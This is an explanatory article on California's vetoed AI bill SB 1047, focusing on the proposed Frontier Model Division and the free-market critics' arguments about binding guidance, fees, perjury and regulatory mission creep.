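# Free-market objections to the Frontier Model Division in California's SB 1047

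## SB 1047, its critics and the ideas they drew on

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as a terrorist using a model to build a biological weapon. Both houses of the legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

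For its first six months, the bill also proposed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division (the Division). The Division would have received developers' safety certifications and issued guidance on how to meet the bill's duties. Fees on developers would have paid for its work. Legislators removed the Division from the bill in August 2024, after free-market writers and business groups had attacked it for months.

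### What the bill required

The first text of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) centered on "hazardous capability", meaning a model's ability to make certain severe harms much easier to cause. These harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human; and other threats of comparable severity.

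Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" such a capability, with a margin for safety. If so, it certified this to the Division under penalty of perjury. If not, it could still train the model but had more duties. It had to protect the model from theft, keep the means to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry practice, and write a safety and security protocol, its own plan for testing the model and preventing catastrophic harm. It also could not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

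The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers, and it called for the state to build a public cluster, CalCompute, for research.

Much of this changed over the following months. In June an Assembly committee dropped the exemption for developers who could certify in advance that a model was safe. Under the final text, every covered developer would have had to write a protocol, hire an outside auditor each year from 2026 and send a statement of compliance to the state's Attorney General, who could have sued.

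Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote and introduced the bill. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that backs it, and SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI; Economic Security California; and the youth-led group Encode. Who shaped the text was disputed from the start. Critics said a small circle with unusual fears had written it, while Wiener, in a statement after the veto, credited "some of the leading AI minds on the planet". The blog Astral Codex Ten, which gives the supporters' side, traces part of the story to an acquaintance who explained AI risk to a state senator in his office.

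### Training compute

The bill used training compute to distinguish the largest models from the rest. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while adjusting a model's internal numbers to fit its training data. The first text set the threshold at 10^26 operations. It also defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold.

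Legislators had practical reasons to use compute as the measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. More compute had also tended to produce more capable models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the same number. The threshold also seemed to spare small firms, because training a model of that size would cost over $100 million, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

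Compute is only a proxy for danger, and even specialists were unsure which existing models exceeded the bill's threshold. The legislative tracker MultiState, in *California's Focus on AI Development*, took it to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, while one of the bill's sharpest critics thought it might miss GPT-4. Computing also gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold covers more developers over time. Better methods also let a smaller model match an older, larger one. Wiener's first draft addressed this by also covering models of similar performance, whatever their compute, but that clause removed much of the protection for small firms. Later versions relied on a separate condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million.

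### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, it cleared two Senate policy committees in April with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. In the Assembly, the privacy committee approved it 8 to 0 on 18 June and the judiciary committee 9 to 1 on 2 July. The Appropriations Committee passed it 11 to 3 on 15 August with heavy amendments, including the one that removed the Division. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day.

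Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Fortune (2024) reported that he called it too broad and wanted rules for AI in high-risk settings instead of rules for large models as such. The Division had been removed from the text six weeks before the veto.

Each house has an appropriations committee that judges bills by what they would cost the state. When a bill's cost passes a fairly low limit, the committee puts it on a holding list called the suspense file. Some weeks later, the committee decides every bill on the list at a single hearing, usually without testimony, and each bill passes, passes with amendments or dies. Members and staff settle the outcomes beforehand, which makes the suspense file a convenient place for a late bargain. SB 1047 went through it twice, in the Senate in May and in the Assembly in August.

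### The critics

Dean Ball wrote the first detailed free-market attack on the bill, within days of its introduction. He was then at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford with a free-market outlook, but he wrote independently in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. *California's Effort to Strangle AI* praised Wiener's record on housing, then argued that the bill would in effect outlaw new open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. Its main example was a phishing email. A hacker, Ball wrote, could claim to be the IT director of a wastewater plant and ask a model for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote such an email when he tried it. He argued that no developer could rule out in advance that a general tool would help with such an attack.

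By the summer Ball had moved to the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. He opposed rules on models but accepted rules on what people do with them, a narrower position than the title of his first piece suggests. He and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein proposed that Congress bar the states from regulating models at all.

Tyler Cowen, a George Mason economist and Bloomberg columnist, gave Ball a larger audience in April by publishing his emailed summary of the case on his blog, in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). In a May 2024 column, reprinted by Financial Advisor (2024), Cowen called state bills the biggest obstacle to AI development and cited a California bill that would require "pre-approval for advanced systems". If he meant SB 1047, he was wrong, because developers certified their own models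 and no official had the power to approve or refuse one. Ball made this point a few weeks later, when he wrote that on paper the Division's job was to put documents in a filing cabinet.

R Street, a free-market institute, made the same mistake in *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, which described a regime of "permission from the state at every turn". The bill did set conditions that developers had to meet before training, and these could have been costly, but developers that met them did not have to wait for anyone's consent.

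Brian Chau was the most combative critic. He ran the Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that opposed most AI regulation, and wrote the newsletter From the New World. After the Senate vote, he warned in the newsletter of rule by "unelected decels" (slang for people who want to slow technology down) and called the Center for AI Safety an extremist organisation.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was much milder in tone. In *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), it accepted government safety standards for AI and objected largely to California setting them. It praised the US Commerce Department's safety work and wanted national standards that would override state ones.

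These writers argued from principle, or at least from a settled view of government, while the trade groups also had members to protect. Chamber of Progress, which technology companies fund, objected in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to certify a model's safety before they could test it. NetChoice, an association of internet companies, predicted that the shutdown requirement would end open-source AI. CalChamber, the state's general business lobby, also opposed the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the start-up investor Y Combinator each sent an open letter against it with hundreds of start-ups, by Chau's count in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*. Both investors profit when young companies grow, and many of those companies build on other firms' models.

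An interest of this sort affects how much weight the number of critics should carry, though it does not make their arguments wrong. Their borrowing from one another also affects that weight. Cowen published Ball, Chau recommended Ball to his readers, and Chamber of Progress quoted Ball. Much of the apparent consensus goes back to Ball's reading of the February text, which legislators amended ten times before the final vote.

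Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, differed from both the writers and the trade groups. It wanted a law on catastrophic risk but objected to penalties before any harm had occurred and to parts of the proposed regulatory system. It said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it, and they adopted many of its suggestions in August. The company then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *In Support of SB 1047*. OpenAI still opposed the bill.

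The bill's opponents also included people with no particular attachment to free markets, such as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democratic members of Congress.

The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered Ball clause by clause. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball acknowledged that their quarrel rested on a profound disagreement about whether AI threatened human existence. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely will see little benefit to outweigh the drawbacks of a new agency, however the bill is redrafted.

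### The economic ideas

Public choice theory uses the tools of economics to study politics. It assumes that officials and legislators respond to incentives much as buyers and sellers do. Its proponents therefore predict what an agency will do more from who controls its budget and who can make trouble for it than from the purpose written into its founding law. George Mason University has long been a centre of this school, and James Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in economics for it, taught there. In a podcast discussion of SB 1047, *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), Rozenshtein described Ball's case against regulating models as a public choice argument, but said he had not yet decided whether he agreed with it.

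Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve an organised interest instead of the public. The economist George Stigler set out the classic account in 1971. In it, that interest is usually the regulated industry, because a few firms with a great deal at stake will organise, while millions of people with a little at stake each will not. Critics of SB 1047 used "capture" more loosely. Ball worried about large AI companies, which fits Stigler's account, but Chau described California as "captured to an extreme ideology", meaning the AI safety movement.

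Mission creep is the gradual expansion of an agency's activity beyond the purpose for which legislators created it. It may result from regulatory capture, or from staff who have too little work and need to justify their budget.

The argument from dispersed knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that the facts needed for good decisions are scattered among many people and change too fast for any central office to collect. Cowen's column applied this idea to safety. He wrote that nobody worked out the dangers of the printing press or the computer beforehand, and that people dealt with problems case by case as they appeared. The analogy is weakest for the harms SB 1047 named, because a society may not be able to learn from an engineered pandemic as it can from a dangerous book.

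The last idea concerns whether government should act before or after harm occurs. It can set safety rules and punish people for breaking them, as with speed limits, or wait for an accident and let the victims sue. SB 1047 contained both approaches, and its critics objected most to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders for breaking a safety rule before anyone has been harmed. Under the February text, a court could order a developer to delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but fines required neither. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. A first violation on a model with $100 million in such costs could therefore have brought a $10 million fine even if nobody was hurt.

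The economic case for waiting is that a firm that must pay for the damage it causes has reason to take sensible precautions, and usually knows better than an official which ones work. That reasoning fails when the damage exceeds anything the firm could pay, as in the standard example of mass casualties, because a larger disaster then costs the firm no more.

Several critics also opposed this kind of liability. Ball objected to holding a developer responsible for what others did with its model, and asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had to guarantee that no one would use their computers for serious crimes. Chau wanted the law to punish "bad actors" and leave research alone. They favored applying ordinary law to the person who commits the crime instead of creating the Division.

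## February 2024: the Division as first drafted and the first objections

SB 1047 created the Division in one section of the Government Code, 11547.6. The 7 February text placed it inside the Department of Technology, whose main work is overseeing the state government's own computer projects. Most of the section was a list of twelve things the Division "shall" do. The section did not provide for a director, a board or a set number of staff.

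### The twelve duties

The Division had to review the certificates that developers submitted each year and publish a summary of its findings. It also had to publish reports of safety incidents, with the developers' names removed.

The Division had to issue guidance "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" from covered models with hazardous capabilities, and this guidance could include "more specific requirements" on the duties the bill gave developers. The Division also had to describe which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency, and what the Governor could order after declaring one.

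As part of its duty to issue guidance, the Division would also have had to accredit outside certifiers, for three years at a time, to certify that developers followed its standards. The February text did not require any developer to hire one.

Many of the listed duties were advisory. The Division would have advised the Attorney General on possible violations and, on request, the Legislature on AI bills. It would have appointed one committee to advise the Governor on emergencies and another to address open-source AI, including tax credits for open-source developers outside the bill's scope. It would also have drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability. The instructions would have directed jurors to consider, for example, whether the developer's safety and security protocol was better or worse than those at comparable companies.

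The Division also had to charge fees to cover its costs and run confidential meetings where developers could share safety practices without breaking antitrust law. Its duty to monitor safety risks and "the functioning of markets" for AI models was worded broadly enough to feed later fears that the Division would widen its own powers.

### How guidance would have become binding

Most of this work was clerical or advisory. The duty to issue guidance was different, because other parts of the bill required developers to follow that guidance. Government guidance normally leaves people free to meet a legal duty in other ways, but the February text took away much of that freedom.

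The bill as first drafted gave the Division's guidance legal force mainly through a defined term, "covered guidance". The term included applicable guidance from the Division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. It also included industry best practices, any safety standards "commonly or generally recognized" by experts in universities or nonprofits, and applicable standards from standards-setting organisations. A developer that could not certify its model as safe had to "implement all covered guidance" before training began, so it would have been legally required to follow the Division's applicable guidance, although the Legislature had never voted on the contents. A developer that hoped to certify its model had to "incorporate" the same guidance in concluding that the model was safe.

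The Division could also add to what the safety and security protocol had to contain, because the bill's list of requirements ended with any "other criteria" that the Division stated in guidance. The protocol also had to explain in detail how the developer would follow covered guidance.

Certificates gave the Division another kind of influence. A developer could not rely on a certificate if it had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk. The bill treated a risk as foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by the Division, the US AI Safety Institute (a new federal office within NIST), any independent testing organisation that either office had cited, or another developer of a comparable model. By citing a private laboratory, the Division could therefore have obliged every developer to take that laboratory's findings into account.

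The February text required the Attorney General to sue on finding reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act. A court could then impose fines of up to 10 per cent of development cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Suppose the Division's guidance called for three outside teams to test whether a model could help design a pathogen, and a developer used two. On a literal reading, that developer would have broken the law even if its tests were excellent and its model harmless.

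The text also set no procedure, such as a public hearing or comment period, for writing guidance. California's general administrative law, which requires public notice and comment for most agency rules, might have applied anyway.

### One developer's dealings with the Division

A hypothetical San Francisco company called Alder plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the bill's compute threshold, at a cost of $200 million excluding salaries.

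Before training, Alder has to decide whether it can reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. The bill makes this easier for companies behind the leaders. Alder can certify its model if the model will score lower on every relevant benchmark than one that already has a certificate, or than one outside the bill that plainly lacks dangerous abilities. Alder then sends the Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, that explains the basis for its conclusion. It probably pays a fee, and is then exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

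But Alder's model is meant to beat everything on the market, so the shortcut doesn't apply. The company takes the required precautions, applies all covered guidance, writes its protocol and sends the Division a copy. It can then start training without waiting for a reply. If it later changes the protocol, it has ten business days to send the new version.

When training ends, Alder runs the tests in its protocol. If the results are good, it can certify the model at this stage, and it would send the Division the test methods and results within 30 days of release. If the results are less reassuring, Alder can still release the model, as long as it adds safeguards and no unreasonable risk of catastrophe remains. It sends no certificate at that point, but it must then send the Division one every year.

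The annual certificate is the most demanding document in the scheme. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, must sign it to confirm that the company has complied with all the developer duties. It describes the model's hazardous capabilities, the test results and the risk that the protocol will prove inadequate. The Division chooses the format and the date, and can ask for other useful information.

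In February, the penalty of perjury applied only to the certificate made before training, not to this annual one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a 2 April hearing, suggested that Wiener extend the penalty to the later certificates. The 16 April version, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put all the certificates under penalty of perjury and still required developers to implement all covered guidance. From mid-April until late June, the bill would therefore have had a senior executive swear each year that the company had followed all the guidance that applied to it.

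Alder must also report safety incidents to the Division within 72 hours of learning of them. These include theft of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), a critical failure of the controls on a dangerous ability, and sustained unsafe behaviour that no user requested. If Alder rents its computers, the company that operates them must keep records on Alder for seven years and give them to the Division or the Attorney General on request.

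If the Division thinks Alder has broken the rules, it can tell the Attorney General, but it cannot fine Alder, sue it, search its offices or order it to stop training. The Attorney General would have to bring the case, and a judge would decide it. Some of the bill's supporters thought this too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked the California Senate Judiciary Committee either to let the Division audit developers or to require audits by certifiers that the Division had approved. The committee's analysis also suggested strengthening the Division's role.

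This limit addresses any fear that the Division could punish companies on its own authority. It does much less to address the complaint about guidance, because the Division would still have written many of the rules that the Attorney General enforced. The Division would also have held most of the evidence, since it would have received the certificates, protocols and incident reports. On paper, the Attorney General had little discretion in February, when the text required a lawsuit wherever there was reasonable cause. By 16 April the wording was that the Attorney General "may" sue.

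### Ball and ITIF on guidance and certificates

In his first post on the bill in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball objected to the requirement that developers implement "all" covered guidance. He listed the sources of that guidance and added, "I guess none of these sources will ever contradict one another?" For example, one body might advise developers to publish their tests so that others can repeat them, while another advises secrecy because the tests reveal how to misuse a model. A developer required to implement both could not comply with the law.

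A court would probably have tried to avoid that result. The bill counted only "applicable" guidance from NIST and the Division and "applicable" standards from standards-setting organisations, so a judge could have set aside a document that did not suit the case. A practice that contradicts a legal duty is also hard to call a best practice. But the word "applicable" did not qualify the standards recognised by experts in universities and nonprofits, which were the vaguest part of the definition, and the bill did not say who would decide which experts counted. Ball's objection was sound as a criticism of the drafting, though a developer facing a real contradiction would have had a good defence.

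ITIF made a similar point on 20 February, calling the duty to implement all covered guidance "a tall order", though it conceded that some readers might find its interpretation pessimistic. By April a coalition of trade associations led by CalChamber had taken up the argument, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody yet knew what would qualify as an industry best practice or a standards-setting organisation, and that California should let the US AI Safety Institute finish its work first.

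Wiener answered that the definition was deliberately open-ended because the field was still changing, and the bill could not list every suitable standard or the bodies that would write them. That is a reasonable argument for letting an office update guidance, but a weaker one for making all such guidance compulsory from the day of publication. The committee, which was friendly to the bill, called the language "arguably overly vague" and wanted concrete standards. It was concerned about prosecutors as well as developers, since vague duties are hard to enforce.

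ITIF's main objection was that a developer had to certify a model's safety before training it, and so before the model existed. ITIF quoted a leading academic paper on frontier regulation, which acknowledged that researchers were uncertain even about the abilities of existing models. Ball had made the same argument in more detail. He accepted that developers could predict a new model's benchmark scores fairly well, but pointed out that particular abilities often emerge unexpectedly during training.

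The trade associations described a "perpetual catch-22", in which a company could not train a model before certifying it or certify it before training it. This misread the bill, which, as the Senate committee replied, required a developer only to determine whether it could certify the model. A company that could not certify its model could still train it after taking the required precautions, and the committee expected most developers to be in that position.

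ITIF had presented both routes, and it was correct on the narrower point that early certification required something close to guesswork. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists". The committee dropped the exemption partly for that reason and partly because it saw little sense in exempting some covered models in a bill that treated all of them as risky. This removed a provision the critics disliked, but it also meant that no covered developer could get an exemption.

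Both critics also overstated their case against the penalty of perjury. Ball wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. ITIF thought that the Division could "seemingly" hold developers liable for a felony if other people misused a model in ways the developers had not predicted. The Division could not prosecute anyone. In California, perjury means wilfully stating as true something one knows to be false, so an honest certificate would not become perjury because someone else later misused the model. But the law treats an unqualified statement of something the signer does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowingly false one. A manager who certified a model on a hunch would therefore have run a real risk, while a careful one who explained the basis for the conclusion would have faced little.

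Wiener responded to the worry anyway. By 20 March the bill protected developers who made a good-faith mistake, if they reported it within 30 days of the end of training and stopped operating the model until they met the other duties. The protection was narrow, because many flaws in a model emerge only after months of public use.

### The fees

Ball objected that the fees would make developers pay for their own regulation. The Division would write standards and advise legislators, and people with the skills to do this are expensive. He thought the fees might be high enough to become "a kind of implicit tax on AI activity".

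The bill required the fees to cover the reasonable costs of administering the section that created the Division, and did not allow them to exceed those costs. The money would have gone into a separate fund, which the Division could spend only after the Legislature appropriated it. The CalCompute cluster came under a different section, so the fees could not have paid for it. Such limits are common in California, where a charge above the reasonable cost of regulation can count as a tax, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house. The state could not lawfully have used the fees to raise general revenue, which is the usual meaning of a tax.

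However, the ceiling would have risen with the Division's costs, which the bill did not limit. A few companies would have paid for all twelve duties, including several that gave developers no particular benefit, such as advising the Governor on emergencies and drafting jury instructions. The Legislature's control over the fund would have been the main check on growth, and legislators have less reason to economise when a handful of large firms are paying.

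The likely amounts still look small beside the cost of a covered model. Suppose, for illustration, that the Division employed 40 people at a full cost of $250,000 each, or $10 million a year, and that five developers split the bill equally. Each would pay $2 million, which is 1 per cent of what Alder is spending on its model. An office ten times that size would cost Alder 10 per cent, so Ball's prediction depended on the Division becoming much larger than its duties seemed to require. A flat fee would also be a greater burden on a newcomer than on Google, and the text did not settle how the Division would divide its costs among developers. The fee clause remained in the June version with its ceiling unchanged.

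### From "implement" to "consider"

Despite the early criticism, the duty to implement all covered guidance remained in the 20 March version of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee considered.

The 16 April version narrowed the definition of the guidance that counted. It dropped standards recognised by university and nonprofit experts, as well as those of standards-setting organisations. It kept guidance from NIST and the Division and the best practices of industry, but only so far as these were relevant to managing the risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities. This dealt with much of Ball's complaint, because three kinds of source were less likely to conflict than the longer original list. The Division's own task also became slightly more modest, since its guidance now had to be "necessary" to prevent unreasonable risks, where the February text had called for guidance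 "sufficient" to prevent them.

The same version nonetheless kept the words "implement all covered guidance" and the Division's power to add criteria for protocols. It also added a duty to take any other "reasonably necessary" measures in light of applicable guidance, including guidance from standards-setting organisations. This moved those organisations from the definition to a clause that gave developers more room for judgement.

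The Senate passed the bill in May with the duty to implement still in it. The California Legislature's text of 5 June kept the duty but reduced the fines for breaking it. Fines now depended on the market price of the computing power used in training, instead of the whole cost of development apart from labour. If computing made up $150 million of Alder's $200 million, the maximum first fine would fall from $20 million to $15 million. Courts could not impose fines for violations before 2026.

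The main change came in amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed for its 18 June hearing and that entered the bill on 20 June. They deleted the definition of covered guidance, the duty to implement it, the Division's power to add criteria for protocols, and the rule that made a risk foreseeable once the Division had identified it. One sentence replaced them, stating that developers "shall consider applicable guidance" from the Division, NIST and other reputable standards-setting organisations. The committee explained most of its amendments at some length but gave no separate reason for this one.

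A duty to "consider" is much weaker. Alder could now read the Division's advice on testing, conclude that its own method was better and keep a record of why. The change also meant that outside certifiers would check whether a developer met the requirements of the bill itself, rather than whether it followed the Division's standards, as in earlier versions.

Guidance would still have had some indirect force. Liability under the bill still depended on whether a developer had taken reasonable precautions and whether a model posed an unreasonable risk, and a court would naturally have looked to the official guidance to decide what was "reasonable". The Division also still had to issue guidance on the "requirements" of the bill's duties, a word that fit poorly with telling developers only to "consider" the guidance. The annual certificate was still made under penalty of perjury, but an executive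 no longer had to swear that the company had implemented every item of guidance. The same amendments gave the Division the firmer power to change the compute threshold by regulation from 2027.

The California Legislature amended the bill again on 3 July, and that version was the last to include the Division. In August, legislators removed the Division but kept the duty to consider guidance, giving the Division's part in it to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), the state agency that oversees the Department of Technology.

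## Spring 2024: the fear that the Division's remit would grow

Some critics worried more about what the Division would do in ten or twenty years than about the powers over covered guidance it would have had from the start. They expected it to expand from preventing catastrophes to regulating schooling, medicine or legal services, because agencies tend to find new work for themselves.

### The argument

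Ball gave the fullest version in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, which he published around 20 June. He aimed it at any regulator of AI models and used SB 1047 as his template. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Over ten to twenty years, AI will threaten the incomes of organised groups with political influence, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers.
2. Regulators come under pressure from those groups, or from politicians who need their support.
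3. The staff of a new office want to prove its value, and an office that exists to prevent rare catastrophes will often have little to do.
4. The largest general-purpose models will do most of the work that threatens those groups, so the office will already regulate the relevant products.
5. Safety duties are vague enough for officials to use them against a company for other reasons.

Ball concluded that the office would gradually become a regulator of how people use AI.

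His example was the teachers' unions. Suppose many parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools begin to close. The unions and friendly legislators want to know whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum and what they tell a child who asks how to make a bomb. The Division has no authority over any of this, but it holds the companies' safety certificates. Experts disagree about what good safety practice is, so an official who looks for a weakness in the certificates will probably find one. A stern letter follows, then perhaps a demand for internal records and a lawsuit. In the next session, grateful legislators give the Division more staff and wider powers.

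In this story, the official uses a real safety duty for an unrelated purpose without anyone misreading the bill's definition of a catastrophe. Careful drafting can't do much to prevent this, because the flexibility that lets a duty suit a changing technology also leaves it open to abuse. The Division's remit formally expands only at the end, when the Legislature votes for it.

Ball thought real catastrophes would give the office little work, since the FBI would take over if a terrorist used a model to attack a water plant. In a milder version of his worry, he told a reader in Hyperdimensional that if the dangers never appeared, the state would be paying two dozen "LLM police" for nothing.

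### Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau

In a debate that spring on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, Ball called the incentives of such an office "the public choice reality". The best-known public choice account of government agencies is the economist William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), which proposes that the head of a bureau tries to get the largest possible budget because pay, reputation and power all tend to rise with it. The legislature knows roughly what the bureau's work is worth but not what it costs, so the bureau can offer a take-it-or-leave-it package of work and budget.

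Suppose a safety review costs $60,000. The first review is worth $95,000 to the legislature, and each further one is worth $10,000 less. The fourth is worth $65,000 and the fifth $55,000, so a legislature that knew the cost would buy four. But eight reviews are worth $480,000 in total, which is what they cost, so a bureau that offers eight or none can get the money for eight. In the simplest form of Niskanen's model, the bureau produces twice the efficient amount and the public gains nothing overall.

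Niskanen's theory explains why a bureau does too much of the same thing, but it accounts for mission creep only if the original work also runs out. That is plausible for the Division, since only a few companies would have trained covered models and each would have filed a handful of documents a year. Economists have also disputed Niskanen's assumptions. Officials may prefer an easier or more interesting job to a larger one, and legislators can order audits or cut budgets. Niskanen later accepted that officials care mostly about the part of the budget they can spend as they like.

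Ball argued in the podcast that fees would protect the Division because the Legislature could not easily cut an office that "funds itself". But the bill still required the Legislature to appropriate the fee income. The claim also fits badly with his June essay, in which officials give in to the unions partly because their budget may be at risk. The bill's wording makes the June version more plausible.

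He also compared the Division to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and is funded largely by fees from the companies it regulates. He blamed the commission for making nuclear power all but illegal. Even if he was right, the commission became very strict about reactors and did not expand into other subjects. It can also refuse a licence, which the Division could not have done.

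### Who made the argument

Ball raised an early version of this concern in February. In a reply to Mowshowitz in Hyperdimensional, he wrote that federal and state governance had for two decades featured agencies "stretching existing law to its breaking point". He added that if officials enforce a law selectively, the question becomes "whose discretion is decisive".

In an email that Cowen published in Marginal Revolution in April, Ball attacked the guarantee of safety and the bill's likely effect on open-source models but didn't mention the Division. Mowshowitz nevertheless credited both men with the warning that new regulators will look for things to regulate.

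On 5 April, three days after the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing, CalChamber described the Division as a body with "an ambiguous and ambitious purview" and "a sweeping array" of regulatory work. CalChamber was worried that the Division's tests and benchmarks would conflict with federal rules, a more immediate concern than the mission creep its wording might suggest. In the passages of its letter that the committee quoted, the trade coalition CalChamber led did not predict that the Division's remit would grow either, but complained of unclear terms and a patchwork of state laws.

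Chau was blunter, writing in From the New World after the Senate vote of 21 May that "unelected bureaucrats" would have powers to "direct criminal liability and change regulatory standards at will". The Division had no say over criminal charges, which prosecutors bring. His claim about standards was closer to the truth, because developers still had to implement the Division's guidance, which it could revise without a vote of the Legislature.

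Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, was inclined to support the bill, but he said in the spring that he also sympathised with the fear that an agency might exploit the bill's ambiguity to expand its scope. By August he wanted the Governor to sign it, but he recalled in the episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that some revisions had seemed to give the new board too much power, and that he had been inclined to withdraw his support.

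### The open-ended clauses

Ball and Chau argued mostly from how agencies behave and cited little of the text. Several clauses would have helped them.

The bill's list of hazardous capabilities ended with other threats to public safety of "comparable severity" to mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, worried about how much the list might cover. The FBI estimated that cybercriminals caused about $12.5 billion in damage in 2023. He reasoned that if 5 per cent of them used the best open model, it would play a part in $625 million of damage, and the bill might then effectively ban any better model.

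Mowshowitz responded to this fear in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, published on 2 May. Two of the harms listed in the bill combined a dollar amount of damage with an aggravating feature, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, so he thought a large dollar amount alone could not be comparable to them. He thought a very large riot might qualify, but scattered harms such as medical errors would have to reach at least billions of dollars. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in much this way, and the bill counted only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Mowshowitz still wanted the text to state that the harm must be acute and not the side effect of a generally useful tool.

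The Division could not have settled the question itself, because the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge. Ball said in the podcast that he didn't believe the Division could lower the threshold of harm. He found the bill looser on two points. "Critical infrastructure" covered hospitals, finance and telecommunications, and inflation would erode the fixed sum of $500 million. At 3 per cent inflation, the sum would halve in real terms in about 23 years. By August legislators had indexed it to inflation and limited the last item on the list of harms to "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

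The Division's duty to monitor "the functioning of markets" concerned competition, which has nothing to do with catastrophes. The duty probably reflected another part of the bill, which required developers of covered models and operators of large clusters to publish uniform prices and not to discriminate unlawfully between customers. Economic Security California wanted those rules because it believed Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models. The monitoring clause allowed the Division to gather information about the market but not to set prices, and the Attorney General would have enforced the pricing rules. Even so, the clause is the critics' best evidence in the text, because it shows that the bill had a second purpose from the outset. Legislators dropped the pricing rules and the Division together in August.

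Under SB 1047, the Division would have advised the Legislature, on request, on any bill related to AI, including bills that had nothing to do with the largest models. Dozens of AI bills were before the Legislature that spring. The clause gave the Division no power over their subjects, but it would have let legislators consult the office on matters outside its remit, and the office could have used its advice to recommend itself for new duties. This fits Ball's story, in which the Division first becomes involved in schooling because it is the agency "with expertise in frontier models".

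**States of emergency.** A committee appointed by the Division would have advised the Governor on when to proclaim an emergency relating to AI and how to respond. One hostile analysis, Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, claimed that the bill concentrated power, "even military power", in the Division. The bill gave the Division no military power. A Governor who proclaims an emergency gains sweeping powers under other laws, such as the power to suspend some state rules and take over private property. But the bill would not have changed the legal test for an emergency, which is broadly a disaster or extreme peril to people or property, and Governors can already take advice from anyone on when to proclaim one.

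The bill would have required courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, which would have helped the state in borderline cases. Such provisions are routine in California, though. The Civil Code has contained one since 1872, and the state's main privacy law has one too. Because liberal construction serves the purposes a law already has, it could hardly have turned an act about catastrophes into one about school curricula.

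CalChamber also criticised the duty to report safety incidents, which covered a model's sustained "unsafe" behaviour without defining "unsafe". Under that wording, the Division could have accumulated reports of many kinds of minor faults in models' behaviour. The August text limited safety incidents to those that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

### The replies

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replied to Ball in the podcast that the Division would have no rulemaking power and would issue no licences. It would receive certificates, he said, and the Attorney General would enforce the law. His account left out the duty to implement the Division's guidance, which came close to rulemaking. It also became less accurate in June, when amendments let the Division change the compute thresholds by regulation.

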